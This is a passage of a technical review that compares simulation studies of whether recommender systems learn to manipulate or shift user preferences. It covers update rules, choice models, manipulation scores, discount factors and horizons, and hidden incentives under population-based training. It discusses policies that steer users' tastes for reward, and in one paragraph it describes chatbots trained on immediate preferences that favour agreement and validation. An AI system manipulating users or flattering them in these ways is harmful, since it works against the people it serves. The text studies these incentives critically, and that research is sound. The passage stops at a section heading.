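Other rules punish a recommender for pushing too hard. In *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026), views *x* and recommendations *u* lie between −1 and 1. A person's next view mixes the views of their neighbors with the term

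*u*·exp(−α(*u* − *x*)²),

which shrinks as the recommendation gets further from what the person already thinks. The aim is to move everyone to 1. With α at 4, showing everyone 0.5 brings them all to 0.5. Showing everyone 0.9 can backfire. For a group that starts in agreement, the formula leads to 0.9 only if the group starts above about 0.55. Otherwise the group ends up near 0.05, even if it started at 0.5.

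Part of this backlash comes from how the formula represents rejection. A rejected recommendation contributes roughly zero to the mix, and zero also represents the neutral view, so the person drifts towards neutral instead of staying where they were. If rejected content had no effect, too strong a push would fail without shifting the person's view.

Personalized recommendations avoid the problem by staying only moderately ahead of each person's current view. For someone at 0.5, the recommendation should be about 0.68. Grünter and colleagues prove that the recommendation with the largest immediate effect is also the best in the long run, so a policy rewarded for persuasion would not need to plan ahead. But their policy's goal includes a target view, so the result is little evidence about whether rewarding a policy for clicks would give it an incentive to shift people's views.

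### Do preferences grow without limit?

Curmei and colleagues argue that two earlier models make implausible predictions. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) presents the first, in which the user has an interest score μ for each item. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). In the simulations, the score rises by a fixed amount when the user clicks the item and falls by the same amount when the user is shown it but doesn't click. If the recommender keeps showing the item, the score tends toward plus or minus infinity. Curmei and colleagues object that people don't develop unbounded interest in one kind of content.

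The best reply is that an infinite score means a certain click, not infinite interest, and a score of 5 already means a 99.3 percent chance of a click. Jiang and colleagues point out that their results carry over to a scale with limits, where interest approaches one end instead of growing forever. The objection is still right that real users don't click on anything with certainty. Curmei and colleagues make this better point elsewhere in their paper, when they call it implausible that someone would consume a single type of content almost all the time. Even at the fastest drift in the simulations, 0.01 per showing, an item needs about 490 showings to go from a 73 percent chance of a click to 99 percent, and users would probably get bored before then.

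The two papers disagree less than the criticism suggests. Jiang and colleagues also analyze a linear rule, in which the next score is (1 + *k*)μ + *b*. Interest diverges if *k* is positive and settles if *k* is between −2 and 0. For a single item, mere exposure is this rule with *k* = −γ, so interest settles. The papers disagree about which sign of *k* describes people, and Jiang and colleagues say the real dynamics are typically unknown.

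Their simulation contains both kinds of item, because they drew the drift at random from −0.01 to 0.01. When the drift is negative, a click lowers interest, which then hovers around indifference. Their statement that interest in every item diverges is therefore true only of the half with positive drift. Even random recommendations push interest in those items to the extremes, only more slowly. Extreme interest alone is therefore not a sign of exploitation, and the same is true of the bands of belief in Sparr's simulation.

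The second target is *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021). Its summary for general readers, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), describes the main assumption as a slight inclination of users to reinforce their opinions. The system gives each item a score *s* and uses it to predict how likely the user is to like the item. The user's true probability of liking it is that prediction plus a drift term, which is proportional to *s*·exp(−*s*²) and also shrinks as the prediction nears certainty.

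For example, with a score of 1 and a user of medium sensitivity (0.5), the system predicts a probability of 73 percent, but the true probability is 85 percent. The system learns from the feedback and raises the score, but the true probability also rises, so the prediction always stays below it. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's vector for the user gets longer at every step.

That vector is the system's estimate of the user's preference. The actual preference is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the criticism that preferences grow without limit does not apply to it. The drift also slows as opinions become stronger. At a score of 2, the gap between the true and predicted values is only half a percentage point, so growth is very slow.

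Curmei and colleagues' second objection is much stronger. In this model the system's estimate directly determines what the user likes, which gets the causation wrong. If the platform reset its estimate to zero, the formula would make the user like every item with a probability of 50 percent, but people keep their tastes when an app resets its estimate of them. A defense of the rule is that the score stands in for the user's existing taste, which is reasonable as long as the system tracks that taste well. But the rule still can't support a test for manipulation, because such a test compares what different policies do to the same user, and under this rule each policy would create a different user.

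Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a field experiment at Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each group. They cut the scores of videos with borderline nudity to a tenth for people who often saw such videos. Those users saw less of this content, and their overall interaction with content rose by up to 2 percent. The experiment did not measure preferences, so it can't confirm the drift. But it suggests that showing people more of what the system has detected they like does not always produce the most engagement.

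### Three rules for the two-item user

For the two-item user, whose reward from item B jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the halfway point, the update rule determines whether the policy can gain anything by showing B. Under mere exposure with a step of 0.1, each showing of B closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the distance after *n* showings is 0.9 to the power *n*. It first falls below 0.5 after 7 showings. Over those showings, the policy collects 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 less reward than it would by showing A. The next 7 showings of B make up the difference, and any after that are a net gain.

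With a step size of 0.01, moving the user's preference halfway takes 69 showings and loses 20.7 in reward. The policy comes out ahead only after 138 steps, so whether shifting the preference is worthwhile depends on how long the session lasts and how much later rewards count.

Now add hedonic adaptation. The user still moves 0.1 of the remaining distance towards B at each step, but a pull towards the starting point also undoes 0.15 of the distance covered so far. The two balance when the user is 40 percent of the way to B:

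0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15 × 0.4

The user never gets halfway, so B always yields 0.2, and even a policy that doesn't discount future rewards should show A. In general, the user settles at step/(step + pull), so a gain can appear only if the step is larger than the pull. Simulating this user with mere exposure alone would show an incentive to manipulate that disappears once the pull is included.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) use a similar rule in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*. They compute a user's next opinion as a weighted average of the original opinion (weight α), the latest opinion (weight β) and the recommendation. If a user always clicks on the same content, their opinion settles at a mix of the original opinion, with weight α/(1 − β), and the recommendation. With α at 0.15 and β at 0.75, that weight is 60 percent, so the user again ends up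 40 percent of the way to the recommendation. The paper's analysis assumes that α is at least as large as β, but the endpoint formula doesn't depend on this. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also consider users who notice the drift and click less. If these users gradually stop clicking, they return to their original opinion and the platform loses its reward.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a model that also has only two items, articles from opposite extremes of a topic. In that model, the recommendations made opinions more extreme, and more extreme opinions raised engagement, creating a self-reinforcing loop.

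Finally, suppose the user wants variety, so that each showing of A moves them a tenth of the way towards B. The policy earns 0.5 while the user is moving and 0.8 once they reach B. Causing the shift requires no sacrifice of reward, and a myopic policy causes it just by showing whatever earns the most reward at the time.

The table assumes a reward for clicks or ratings, except in the last row, where the reward is for persuasion.

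| Update rule | Strategy it rewards | Verdict it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Lead users to the items that pay most once familiar | Manipulation, if some destinations pay better than others |
| Preferences follow surprise | Probably, manage expectations | Unclear, since preferences swing even without planning |
| Return to baseline | Serve the baseline tastes | No manipulation |
| Mere exposure plus a pull to baseline | Depends on which is stronger | Manipulation only if exposure can carry users far enough |
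| Biased assimilation | Repeat the closest item | Users change, but planning adds almost nothing |
| Clicks reinforce interest | Repeat items whose appeal grows with clicks | Users drift to extremes even under random recommendations |
| Opposing content hardens views | Show unwelcome items first, then the user's own side | Manipulation, with a visible costly phase |
| Users discount distant views | Stay moderately ahead of each user | Personalized steering works, uniform pressure can backfire |

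## How the choice model and the measure change the result

Even with the same preference-update rule, researchers can reach a different finding about manipulation if they change the choice model, which turns a simulated user's preferences into clicks, or the measure they use to judge the policy.

### From preferences to clicks

Other recommender simulations use the same logit formula as Carroll and colleagues, in which the chance of picking an item grows exponentially with how well it matches the user. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) calls it a standard choice model. The paper divides the match by a "temperature" instead of multiplying it by β, so a high temperature has the same effect as a low β.

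Suppose a feed holds two items, one that the user values at 1 and one at 0. The user picks the better item with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 50 percent when β is 0, 73 percent when it is 1 and 98 percent when it is 4. A policy rewarded for engagement therefore gets 0.25 more reward per step from a user with β at 4 than from one with β at 1. Both users like the same things, but the one with the lower β more often picks the item they value at 0.

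The policy would lose nothing if the feed contained only good matches. In the 2022 experiment it couldn't build such a feed, because Carroll and colleagues restricted it to six broad mixtures to make training easier. With narrower feeds, the policy would have gained less by moving users to where they are more predictable.

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users also have to pick something at every step. If the reward had been one point per click, every policy would have earned the same total, and changing users would not have increased it. The paper mentions adding an option to pick nothing. Suppose that option has value 0 and the recommender shows a single item with match *s*. The chance of a click is then 1/(1 + e^(−β*s*)). As β goes from 1 to 4, this chance rises from 62 to 88 percent for an item the user likes (*s* = 0.5) and falls from 38 to 12 percent for one the user dislikes (*s*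 = −0.5). Under this choice model, a more predictable user (higher β) clicks more often if the policy knows their tastes and less often if it guesses badly.

The logit formula also rules out some kinds of manipulation in advance. Under the formula, adding a third item to a list never changes the ratio between the chances of the first two, but people's choices do sometimes shift in this way. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) simulates a traveler who chooses by regret, so an option loses appeal for every respect in which another option on the list is better. Shown a slow, cheap option (time 0.8, price 0.2) and a fast, expensive one (time 0.1, price 0.8), the traveler picks the fast one 39 percent of the time and the slow one 35 percent. If the list also includes a decoy that is worse than the slow option on both counts (time 1.0, price 0.4), and the traveler looks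 at all three, the slow option becomes the more likely choice, at 33 percent to the fast one's 24. The total chance of a click rises from 74 to 76 percent.

A policy can therefore gain a little by steering this traveler away from their favorite, even though their preferences haven't changed. Under a logit formula, the fast option would remain more likely to be chosen than the slow one whatever the policy added to the list, so a test for this kind of manipulation would always be negative.

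Some recent simulations have no choice formula. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model reads a user profile, the user's recent selections and a list of items, then selects one item or none. The prompt asks for decisions "consistent with your persona and previous interactions". That instruction is a strong assumption in a study of whether recommendations narrow people's interests, because if a recommender has already narrowed the recent selections, a model that follows the prompt will tend to keep them narrow.

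### Simulated choices against real ones

Hazrati and Ricci, in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, complain that researchers had proposed several plausible choice models, but nobody had shown that any of them generated choices close to real ones. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, checked 14 versions of common choice models against the films that 2,461 people had rated above 3 on the site MovieLens. They ran each version with five recommenders for 24 rounds of 30 days, covering 2009 and 2010.

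They measured agreement in two ways. One was the share of rounds in which a simulated user picked at least one film that the real user had rated in that round. The other was how closely the genre mix of the simulated history matched that of the real history by the end.

With ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, the best and worst choice models swapped places depending on the measure. The model in which the chance of a pick falls by a factor of about four with each place down the list ranked first of the 14 on genres (0.871 out of 1) and last on matching films (1.6 percent of rounds). A model in which the chance falls much more slowly ranked last on genres (0.842) and first on matching films (3.4 percent).

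The likely reason is the number of films the simulated users watch. If the formulas give each of the ten recommended films a separate chance, the steep rule picks about 8 films in two years and the flat one about 82. Real users averaged about 50. Adding 8 films can hardly move a user's history away from its original genres, while adding 82 gives many chances to include a film the real user also watched. Among the ten rules of these two types, the genre score falls steadily as the number of picks rises. The "most realistic" users by this measure watched about a sixth as many films as real users. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of picks affects their measures.

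They also found that no single rule suited most people. With ItemKNN, the steep rule fit genres best for only 25.8 percent of users. Giving each user their own best-fitting rule raised the average genre score with the other two personalized recommenders, but only from 0.873 to 0.875 with one and 0.878 with the other. They chose and tested these rules on the same two years of data, so the gain on new data might be even smaller.

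A choice model that fits people well at the start may fit them less well later. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025), the same researchers used the listening histories of 1,262 people who were 12 to 25 years old at the start. Their simulated listeners favor genres they have played often or recently, and a constant sets the balance between frequency and recency. The researchers fitted this constant to each person over about six months, then let the simulation run for four more years.

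For listeners who began at 13, the similarity between simulated and real genres fell from 0.684 in the first four weeks to 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by age 17. Alternative music made up 21.1 percent of the simulated artists at the start and 21.6 percent at the end, while its real share fell from 17.1 to 12.9 percent. The study was designed around children, but the similarity fell about as much at every age.

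Real people's tastes evidently change for reasons that this simulation leaves out, such as growing up, friends and fashion. When a simulation omits these causes, every shift in a simulated user's tastes looks as if the recommender caused it.

### A wrong choice model

Carroll and colleagues' method estimates users' preferences from their clicks, so it has to assume a choice model. In the test described earlier, a wrong choice model hardly harmed the estimates but made predictions of what users picked worse. A company could therefore compare choice models on its ordinary logs and keep the one that predicts best.

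The test was fairly mild, though, because the false choice model was still a logit formula and was wrong only about how β varies around the circle of preferences. The result therefore provides little evidence about users who respond to decoys or often pick nothing.

A model can also predict choices accurately and still get the preferences wrong, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In the logit formula, choices depend only on β multiplied by the match, so a preference with β at 1 produces the same clicks as one half as strong with β at 2. Their experiment avoids this ambiguity by giving all preferences the same length, but real tastes differ in strength. If a policy made someone's clicks more consistent, the clicks alone couldn't show whether it had strengthened their preferences or just made them choose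 more carefully.

### One line of code

In a 2018 simulation, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt found that recommenders make users' behavior more alike than an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true preferences would. To measure this, they paired each user with the most similar other user, divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that either had, and averaged the results.

Winecoff and colleagues spent months replicating the result. At first they paired users by their true preferences, which never change in this simulation. Chaney and colleagues had paired them by the algorithm's own estimates, which change whenever it retrains. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds. Winecoff and colleagues compared the two over 400 trials, each with 10 rounds of random recommendations followed by 90 rounds of real ones.

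With the original pairing, every other recommender homogenized users more than the ideal recommender did. With pairing by true preferences, two of the main algorithms (matrix factorization and content filtering) homogenized users less than the ideal recommender, which homogenized them far more than random recommendations did.

Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, but the two measure different things. Pairing users by the algorithm's estimates of their preferences tends to find high overlap even when the estimates are wrong, because the algorithm shows similar items to users with similar estimates. Pairing users by their true preferences shows whether people with the same tastes end up with the same items. An ideal recommender should produce a lot of this second kind of overlap, so a high value may mean that the recommender serves users well.

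The same problem runs through the wider debate on filter bubbles, in which recommendations supposedly narrow what people see and like. Winecoff and colleagues compare four simulations:

| Simulation | What it measures | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues, 2018 | Overlap between pairs of users | Recommenders make users too alike |
| Mansoury and colleagues, 2020 | Shift from each user's initial preferences, and the gap between men and women | Feedback loops amplify a bias towards popular items |
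| Jiang and colleagues, 2019 | Change within one user over time | Users' own dynamics cause the narrowing, and recommenders alter its speed |
| Aridor and colleagues, 2020 | Distance between items that one user consumes in succession | Recommenders can prevent narrowing |

The first and last conclusions can both be true. Suppose one person watches only westerns and another only musicals, and a recommender gives both the same varied list of hits. Each person's range widens while the two become more alike. Aridor and colleagues also measured the overlap between users, and on that measure they agreed with Chaney and colleagues that recommendations make users more similar. But the simulations also differ in their items, users and recommenders, so Winecoff and colleagues warn against attributing all of the disagreement to definitions.

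Even with one definition, the result can depend on which numbers researchers compare. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* uses purchases from Amazon and listening data from Last.fm to simulate users who follow recommendations a fixed fraction of the time. Users who followed them more often could end the simulation with more varied consumption than those who followed them less, yet at every fraction, each person's consumption became less varied over time. In an invented example, variety might fall from 50 to 40 among occasional followers and from 60 to 45 among frequent ones. Recommendations then seem to broaden consumption if researchers compare the two groups at the end (45 with 40), but to narrow it if they compare frequent followers at the end with the same users at the start (45 with 60).

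Some of the narrowing may also come from the choice model. When these users choose for themselves, 40 percent of the candidates are the items they have consumed most often.

### A score for manipulation

Zhu and colleagues devised two measures of manipulation. Before any recommender acts, they show each simulated user every item on its own and record the chance of a click. The items with the highest chances are the user's favorites. They then compute the click-through rate (CTR), the average chance of a click on each item in a list, and the favorite click-through ratio (FCTR), the share of clicks that go to favorites. If a list has three items with click chances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and only the second is a favorite, CTR is 1.8/3 = 0.6 and FCTR is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5.

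The Manipulation Score compares a list with an "unbiased" one (subscript U), which has the same items in order of initial preference:

ManiScore = exp( max{(FCTR_U − FCTR)/(FCTR_U + FCTR), 0} + max{(CTR − CTR_U)/(CTR_U + CTR), 0} )

The first term measures how far favorites lose out, and the second measures how much the platform gains. The score is 1 if neither happens, and it can't exceed e², or about 7.4.

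In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues simulated users with a neural network fitted to recorded clicks for 35,000 search queries. They trained three algorithms on data that came half from the unbiased ordering and half from a greedy search for the ordering with the most clicks.

| Ordering | CTR | FCTR | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.196 | 0.838 | 1.00 |
| DeepFM (scores each item separately) | 0.201 | 0.747 | 1.12 |
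| SetRank (considers the whole list) | 0.203 | 0.729 | 1.14 |
| LambdaFM (like DeepFM, but trained on pairs) | 0.201 | 0.719 | 1.15 |
| Greedy | 0.232 | 0.550 | 1.38 |

Zhu and colleagues single out SetRank, which got the most clicks of the three trained algorithms, but LambdaFM has the higher score. This is possible because the formula adds its two terms, so a list can score highly just by putting favorites at a disadvantage. A list that halves the favorites' share of clicks without gaining any clicks would score exp(1/3), or about 1.40, which is more than the greedy ordering's average. By the paper's definition, manipulation requires that the platform gain from the change, so such a list would be a bad recommendation, not manipulation. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would fix this.

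Another of Zhu and colleagues' checks has the same weakness. After training on purely greedy data, SetRank placed the user's favorite and least favorite items both at an average position of 3.00 out of 5, while DeepFM placed them at 2.56 and 3.47. They conclude that SetRank manipulates more, but shuffling the list at random would also give an average of 3.00 for both items.

They also write that this experiment shows real users can be heavily manipulated. But real people supplied only the original clicks, and the simulation treated each list as a separate interaction, so preferences didn't change from one list to the next. The experiment does show that the order of a list can affect which items a realistic click model selects.

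For longer sessions they use a second measure, Preference Shift. It compares a ranked list of the user's favorites before the session, *L*₀, with the list after *r* rounds, *L*ᵣ:

PSᵣ = 1 − (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*d*−1) · (number of items shared by the top *d* of both lists)/*d*

The sum runs over all depths *d*, and a smaller *p* puts more weight on the top of the lists. Identical lists give 0 and lists with no items in common give 1.

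In a simulation built from a games company's logs, algorithms that tracked recent clicks had a Preference Shift of 0.764 to 0.769, compared with 0.756 to 0.758 for the same algorithms without recent clicks. All the training data in this comparison came from a policy trained purely to maximize clicks. When most of the data came from the unbiased ordering instead, the algorithms that ignored recent clicks shifted preferences more. Anyone who claims that one algorithm is more manipulative than another therefore needs to specify the training data.

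The results of the search experiment also depended on the data. As Zhu and colleagues raised the greedy share, all three algorithms tended to get more clicks, with a smaller share of those clicks on favorites. In the simulation with travelers and decoys, DeepFM changed smoothly as the share of manipulative data grew, but SetRank changed in sudden jumps.

### Initial preferences or natural drift

In the games simulation, a policy that always ranked items by users' initial preferences had a Preference Shift of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the policy trained to maximize clicks. Most of the measured shift therefore occurs even under a policy that isn't designed to change preferences, which makes the trained policy's score less alarming than it looks on its own.

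Two baselines can give very different results for the two-item user. Suppose this user is drifting towards B, perhaps because of friends, and covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step whatever the recommender shows. They pass the halfway point after 7 steps, when the reward for B jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. In a 20-step session, a myopic policy shows A for 7 steps and then B for the remaining 13, without influencing the user.

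The policy scores 7 × 0.5 + 13 × 0.8 = 13.9 under the user's current preferences and 6.1 under their initial preferences, which always value B at 0.2. The gap of 7.8 makes the policy look highly manipulative. The policy also scores 13.9 under the preferences the user would have developed anyway, so the gap is zero if those are the baseline instead.

Now suppose each showing of B also moves the user a tenth of the remaining distance, on top of the drift. A policy that shows B from the start gets the user past halfway after 4 steps instead of 7. Its gap is 9.6 against initial preferences, not much more than that of the policy with no influence. Against natural drift it is 1.8, from the three steps in which the user likes B earlier than they otherwise would have. The drift baseline isolates the policy's contribution much better. (The push doesn't even pay, since this policy earns 13.6 in total.)

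But natural drift is much harder to know than initial preferences, because it depends on an update rule that researchers have to assume or estimate. Initial preferences are still a poor substitute. In the listening study by Ungruh and colleagues, a recommender that only kept up with the teenagers' changing tastes from 13 to 17 would seem to have changed those tastes considerably if it were judged against their preferences at 13.

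Carroll and colleagues' finding that the far-sighted policy is worse than the myopic one doesn't depend much on how the baselines are weighted. The far-sighted policy scores 1.78 higher on current preferences but lower on both baselines, which are initial preferences and natural drift. They gave each baseline the same weight as current preferences, a weight of 1, but the far-sighted policy would score lower overall at any baseline weight above about 0.34. The threshold is 0.57 if natural drift is the only baseline and 0.86 if initial preferences are the only baseline.

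Some kinds of influence don't show up against either baseline. Suppose showing A stops the two-item user's drift. A policy that always shows A earns 0.5 per step under current, initial and drifted preferences, so both gaps are zero. Without the policy, the user would have come to like B and received 0.8 per step from it. The measure doesn't capture this because it scores only the items the user consumed, not the ones the policy kept them from wanting.

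## Discount factor, episode length and the speed of preference change

A policy that changes a user's preferences often gets less reward at first and more later. Whether the later gain outweighs the early loss depends on how quickly the preferences change and how much weight later rewards receive.

### The break-even point

Suppose a policy can earn a steady reward *a* by serving the user as they are. It can instead accept a lower reward *b* for *k* steps, after which the user has changed and every further step earns *c*. With a discount factor δ, a reward *t* steps away counts for δ^*t* of its face value. In a session with no end, the total from changing the user minus the total from serving them is

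[δ^*k*(*c* − *b*) − (*a* − *b*)] / (1 − δ).

Changing the user therefore pays when

δ^*k* > (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*).

With the two-item user, the policy earns 0.5 per step from A, and from B it earns 0.2 at first and 0.8 after the halfway point, so the right-hand side is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Changing the user's preference therefore increases the policy's return if rewards received once the user has moved are discounted by less than half. If sessions are finite and training doesn't discount, the change increases the return only if the session lasts longer than *k*(*c* − *b*)/(*c* − *a*) steps, which is 2*k* for this user.

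The table applies both conditions to the two-item user under mere exposure, where each showing of B moves the user's preference toward B by a fixed share of the remaining distance.

| Malleability | Showings of B needed (*k*) | Break-even discount factor | Undiscounted session must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.906 | 14 steps |
| 0.01 | 69 | just above 0.990 | 138 steps |
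| 0.001 | 693 | just above 0.999 | 1,386 steps |

A researcher who trained on the user with malleability 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99 would find no manipulation, provided the training worked, because changing the user would earn 49.99 in total, just under the 50 from leaving them alone. At a discount factor of 0.999, changing the same user would earn 760, compared with 500 for leaving them alone.

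In every row, the break-even discount factor is close to 1 minus the malleability. Each step multiplies the user's distance from B by 1 minus the malleability and the weight of future rewards by the discount factor. With these payoffs, the policy gains only if the distance halves before the weight does. A discount factor of 0.99 is therefore high enough if the user changes in 7 steps, but too low if the change takes 100. Other payoffs would move the threshold, but it would still depend on how fast the user changes and how fast future rewards lose weight.

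The effect of a discount factor depends on how long a step is. At 0.99, the weight of a reward halves about every 69 steps, which is about three and a half hours if each step is a three-minute video and more than two months if each step is a day. Malleability per step also depends on step length, so researchers can't copy either number from one simulation to another without checking what a step represents.

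The effects of discounting and short sessions also reinforce each other. In a 20-step session, the user who needs 7 showings to change is worth changing only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.938, compared with 0.906 in an endless session.

By similar arithmetic, Kasirzadeh and Evans's result depends on their 30-step sessions. For their strong-left reader, at the average polarization factor, showing one right-wing item loses 0.3 of a click and then adds 0.022 of a click to each left-wing item shown later, so it takes 14 later steps to make up the loss. If the recommender spends eight steps on profiling, a 22-step session leaves too few steps for this, and the incentive to polarize this reader disappears. Keeping the 30 steps but lowering the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.95 would also remove the incentive.

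### Longer horizons can add an incentive or remove one

Carroll and colleagues (2024) use "horizon" for the number of steps over which a policy maximizes reward. In their example of Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist, influencing him earns −100 at the first step, because he objects, and 100 at each later step. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step. With *k* = 1, the break-even length from the formula above is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. This matches their finding that influencing Bob becomes worthwhile at a horizon of three.

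They also prove a general result for simple problems in which a person has one of two reward functions (ways of evaluating what the system does) and a particular action permanently switches them from the original one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the long run after the switch than without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The reward lost by switching is lost only once, so it matters less as the horizon grows.

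The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, which is the harder question in practice. It also assumes that the change is permanent. If preferences drift back, the policy has to keep giving up reward to maintain the change, which may not be worthwhile at any horizon.

Shorter horizons are safer against slow influence, because a policy trained over five steps can't learn a strategy that needs ten. But some kinds of influence increase reward only when the horizon is short. In the example of the user who loses trust after clickbait, a policy with a horizon of one step always shows clickbait while the user still trusts the recommendations. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that the same change could reward a policy for building addictive habits, which takes longer than getting a click. That part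 of their example is hypothetical, and they say it is still unknown whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

Short horizons cause a similar problem in chatbots. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that companies should optimize language models for users' well-being, says that training on immediate preferences favors agreement and validation even when these harm the user later. A company that shortened the horizon to prevent slow manipulation would leave this incentive in place.

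Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influencing a person yields more total reward than leaving them alone only at intermediate horizons. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
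| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A researcher who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence at either and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between. The example is somewhat artificial because the system can't stop influencing the person once it has started. If it could stop when the reward per step fell below 1, and the reward then returned to 1, influence would remain worthwhile at every longer horizon.

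"Horizon" can also mean either the length of an episode, after which everything ends, or how far ahead the policy looks each time it acts in a continuing service. In the clickbait example, the best policy for a fixed-length episode shows real news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because there are no later steps in which lost trust could reduce its reward. A policy that looks at least two steps ahead in a continuing service never shows clickbait to a trusting user. A simulation with fixed-length sessions may therefore produce manipulation in the final steps that a continuing service would not reward, if the policy can detect when the session is about to end.

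### Shifting users without planning

Setting the discount factor to 0 removes any reward for planning to change a user, but the policy can still change them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a recommender that never plans ahead and whose formulas treat preferences as fixed. The recommender estimates the user's preferences from their ratings and favors items that match the estimate, to a degree set by an exploitation constant.

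The user follows a version of mere exposure in which malleability shrinks roughly as ρ/*t* after *t* recommendations. The recommender's estimate also changes more slowly as data accumulate, at a rate of about 1/*t*, so ρ is the user's speed of change relative to the recommender's. Lankireddy and colleagues show that the estimate and the user's preferences eventually settle at the same point, which is the average of the items the recommender shows.

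The condition that determines the possible end points doesn't contain ρ, so the relative speed has no effect on them. In the numerical example, the estimate closely tracks the user when ρ is 0.01 and lags behind when ρ is 10. The preferences take very different paths in the two cases but appear to reach the same end point.

The exploitation constant affects where users' preferences end up. In an example with three items, three users with different initial tastes converged on the same preferences when the constant was 7, but stronger exploitation, with a constant of 8, made their early differences last. The recommender had no incentive to cause either outcome.

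The result about speed, however, describes what happens after unlimited time, so it is of little use for predicting any real session. If the recommender always showed the same item, the user's distance from it would shrink roughly as *t* to the power −ρ. With ρ at 0.01, halving the distance would take more than 10^30 recommendations. A slow user and a fast user may have the same end point, but only the fast one would get near it within a year of use. If there are several possible end points, the speed could also affect which one a user reaches.

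### How training with a discount factor of 0 can reward influence

Even with a discount factor of 0, other parts of the training procedure can lead a learner to favor actions that raise future rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, while cooperating raises the reward at the next step by 1. Cooperation therefore gives a higher return only if the discount factor is above 0.5. A learner trained at 0 should always defect, so Krueger and colleagues count frequent cooperation as a failed test.

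Ordinary training almost always passed, but population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it tends to score well and be copied. Each learner still trains with a discount factor of 0, but the selection between learners favors actions that bring later benefits. Failures were most common with large populations (the largest had 1,000 learners) and short intervals between rounds of copying.

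Selection over longer periods can't fully explain the cooperation, because learners also cooperated when the procedure selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so cooperation correlates with high rewards even though it doesn't raise the reward at the current step.

Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used, can fail for a similar reason without any population. In 10 of 30 runs by Krueger and colleagues with a discount factor of 0, the learner cooperated most of the time. When it switches to defecting, it gets one high reward and then a run of low ones, because it is playing against its own defections. Its estimate of the reward for defecting falls, and it goes back to cooperating. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to produce this, and without those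 conditions the learner always defected. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning usually behaves this way.

Krueger and colleagues then built a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learns to predict which article a user will click on, and gets no reward for anything that happens later. Showing a type of article increases the user's interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. Users' preferences and the mix of users therefore change under any recommender. The researchers wanted to know whether population-based training would make both change more.

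The study compared 20 learners with and without selection, which kept the learners with the most accurate predictions every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with larger shifts when accuracy was above 60 percent and smaller shifts when it was below.

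This is weaker evidence than the prisoner's dilemma. Accuracy partly results from the shift, because users are easier to predict when only one type remains on the platform. Comparing learners at equal accuracy therefore doesn't fully separate better prediction from influence. The pattern also held only if the mix of users changed faster than their interests, so the finding again depended on the relative speed of two changes.

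Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through the copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy moves on before it can benefit, and the next learner there gets the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and selection at every step. With Q-learning, no run ended in mostly cooperative behavior.

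In the news recommender, context swapping made no significant difference to the shifts when combined with selection. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the user populations diverge, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another. This is a serious limitation, since platforms whose users change in different ways are where one would want to use context swapping.

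A company can create this kind of selection without population-based training. Suppose it trains several recommenders to maximize the next click, runs each for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users. The discount factor is still 0, but the company has selected for effects that take a month to appear. A simulation that includes only the training step would leave out this selection.

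### Null results and weak optimizers

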